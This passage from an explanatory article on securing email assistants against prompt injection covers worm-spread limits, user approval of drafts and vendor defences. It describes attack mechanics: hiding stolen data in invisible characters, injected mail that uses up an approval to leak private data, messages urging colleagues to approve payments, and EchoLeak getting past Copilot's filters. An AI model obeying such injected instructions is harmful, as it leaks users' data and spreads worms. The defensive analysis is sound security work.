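With these restrictions in place, the doctored advertisement might still escape Ben's spam folder. It would then reach a few colleagues as plain text, without the picture that had changed its label. Their assistants would probably classify it as spam, as the test assistant did when the advertisement carried its original picture.

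A wrong label would also gain the attacker little, since anyone can reach Ben's list by writing something worth forwarding. Dongol applies similar reasoning to leaks. If Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't. An injection that also obtains a password reset code reveals more, so it counts as a leak. But his proofs don't cover harmful actions that leak nothing, such as forwarding spam.

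An attack written in text could still travel from list to list. If Anna is on Ben's list and Carla is on Anna's, a message could reach Carla even though Ben never chose her. The daily limit would slow this down, but the number of people on each list matters more. Suppose each assistant forwards a given message only once, to three people. If half of them have a vulnerable assistant and the attack works on 90% of those, each infected assistant infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 others on average, and the number of infections grows. With one person on each list, the average can't exceed 1, even in an office where everyone has the same assistant, so the worm could pass along a chain of people but couldn't multiply.

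Ben would lose some convenience. The original assistant could try to work out who would want Anna's note about the seminar, but this one sends everything it forwards to the same people. Ben could set up several lists, such as one for seminars and one for invoices, and let the reader choose one by name. Colleagues would also have to ask him for the attachments. A milder rule might remove only attachments from strangers, but the retrieval-based worm showed that a hostile message can come from someone the user knows.

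### Asking the user

The new sorter saves replies as drafts, so Ben has to send them himself. When an assistant can only write drafts, no copy of a worm can leave unless the user sends it, and a user who reads every draft carefully could stop most outbreaks. But Cohen and colleagues call it bad practice to make users compensate for a system's weaknesses.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think user approval suits an email assistant fairly well, since people who have asked for an email are usually willing to look at it before it goes out. They also identify several ways it can fail. An attacker can hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen, so even a careful user might approve the leak. Long messages are harder to check on a smartwatch or through a voice assistant than at a desk. Skipping approval for mail within a company is risky because an injected message could ask a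 colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security warning, and a worm could spread freely among employees who use the same assistant.

Approval should also cover the exact email to be sent. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the system treats this as permission to send any one email. A hostile message makes the model send her private data first. That uses up the permission, so her own reply isn't sent. If her approval covers only the exact reply, the system blocks any other email. The interface also has to wait for the user's approval before acting, whereas Notion AI saved edits before the user had approved them.

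People may stop reading these requests when there are too many of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions confirmation fatigue and the risk that attackers will manipulate the approver. Both warnings are plausible, but neither paper measures how often people miss a malicious action.

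Approval could become routine if malicious requests are rare. Suppose Ben's assistant asks him to approve 20 emails on each of 20 working days, or 400 a month. If one of them is malicious, he could approve everything without looking and be right 99.75% of the time, so his experience would give him little reason to keep checking.

As with the Virtual Donkey, approval can stop an outbreak without catching every malicious email, but a single mistake can still leak a password.

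A system can also ask users for approval less often. Because CaMeL tracks where values come from, its interpreter can ask only before sensitive actions that depend on untrusted data. Each request could also give a specific reason, such as "This address came from a stranger's email", so that Ben knows what to check, which he wouldn't learn from a standard request to approve an email.

### What the vendors use

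OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes several protections for the company's browser agent. The agent is supposed to ask the user for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. Users can also run it without logging in to their accounts, which limits what a successful attack can reach. OpenAI uses the attacks that its automated attacker discovers to train the agent and to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

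Google's fixes for Gemini after the calendar-invitation attacks also combined confirmation requests with filters. EchoLeak got past filters that Microsoft's Copilot already had. CaMeL and FIDES are research designs from Google and Microsoft, so their results don't show how well Gemini or Copilot is protected.

In the December 2025 post, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and adds that its nature makes deterministic security guarantees difficult. That difficulty is easier to accept for a browser agent than for Ben's sorter, because a browser agent often has to read a page before it can tell what to do next, and the page may offer hundreds of possible actions. The sorter has only three actions, and its developer can limit the damage from each even if the model can still be fooled.

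OpenAI also advises users to give agents specific tasks and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".
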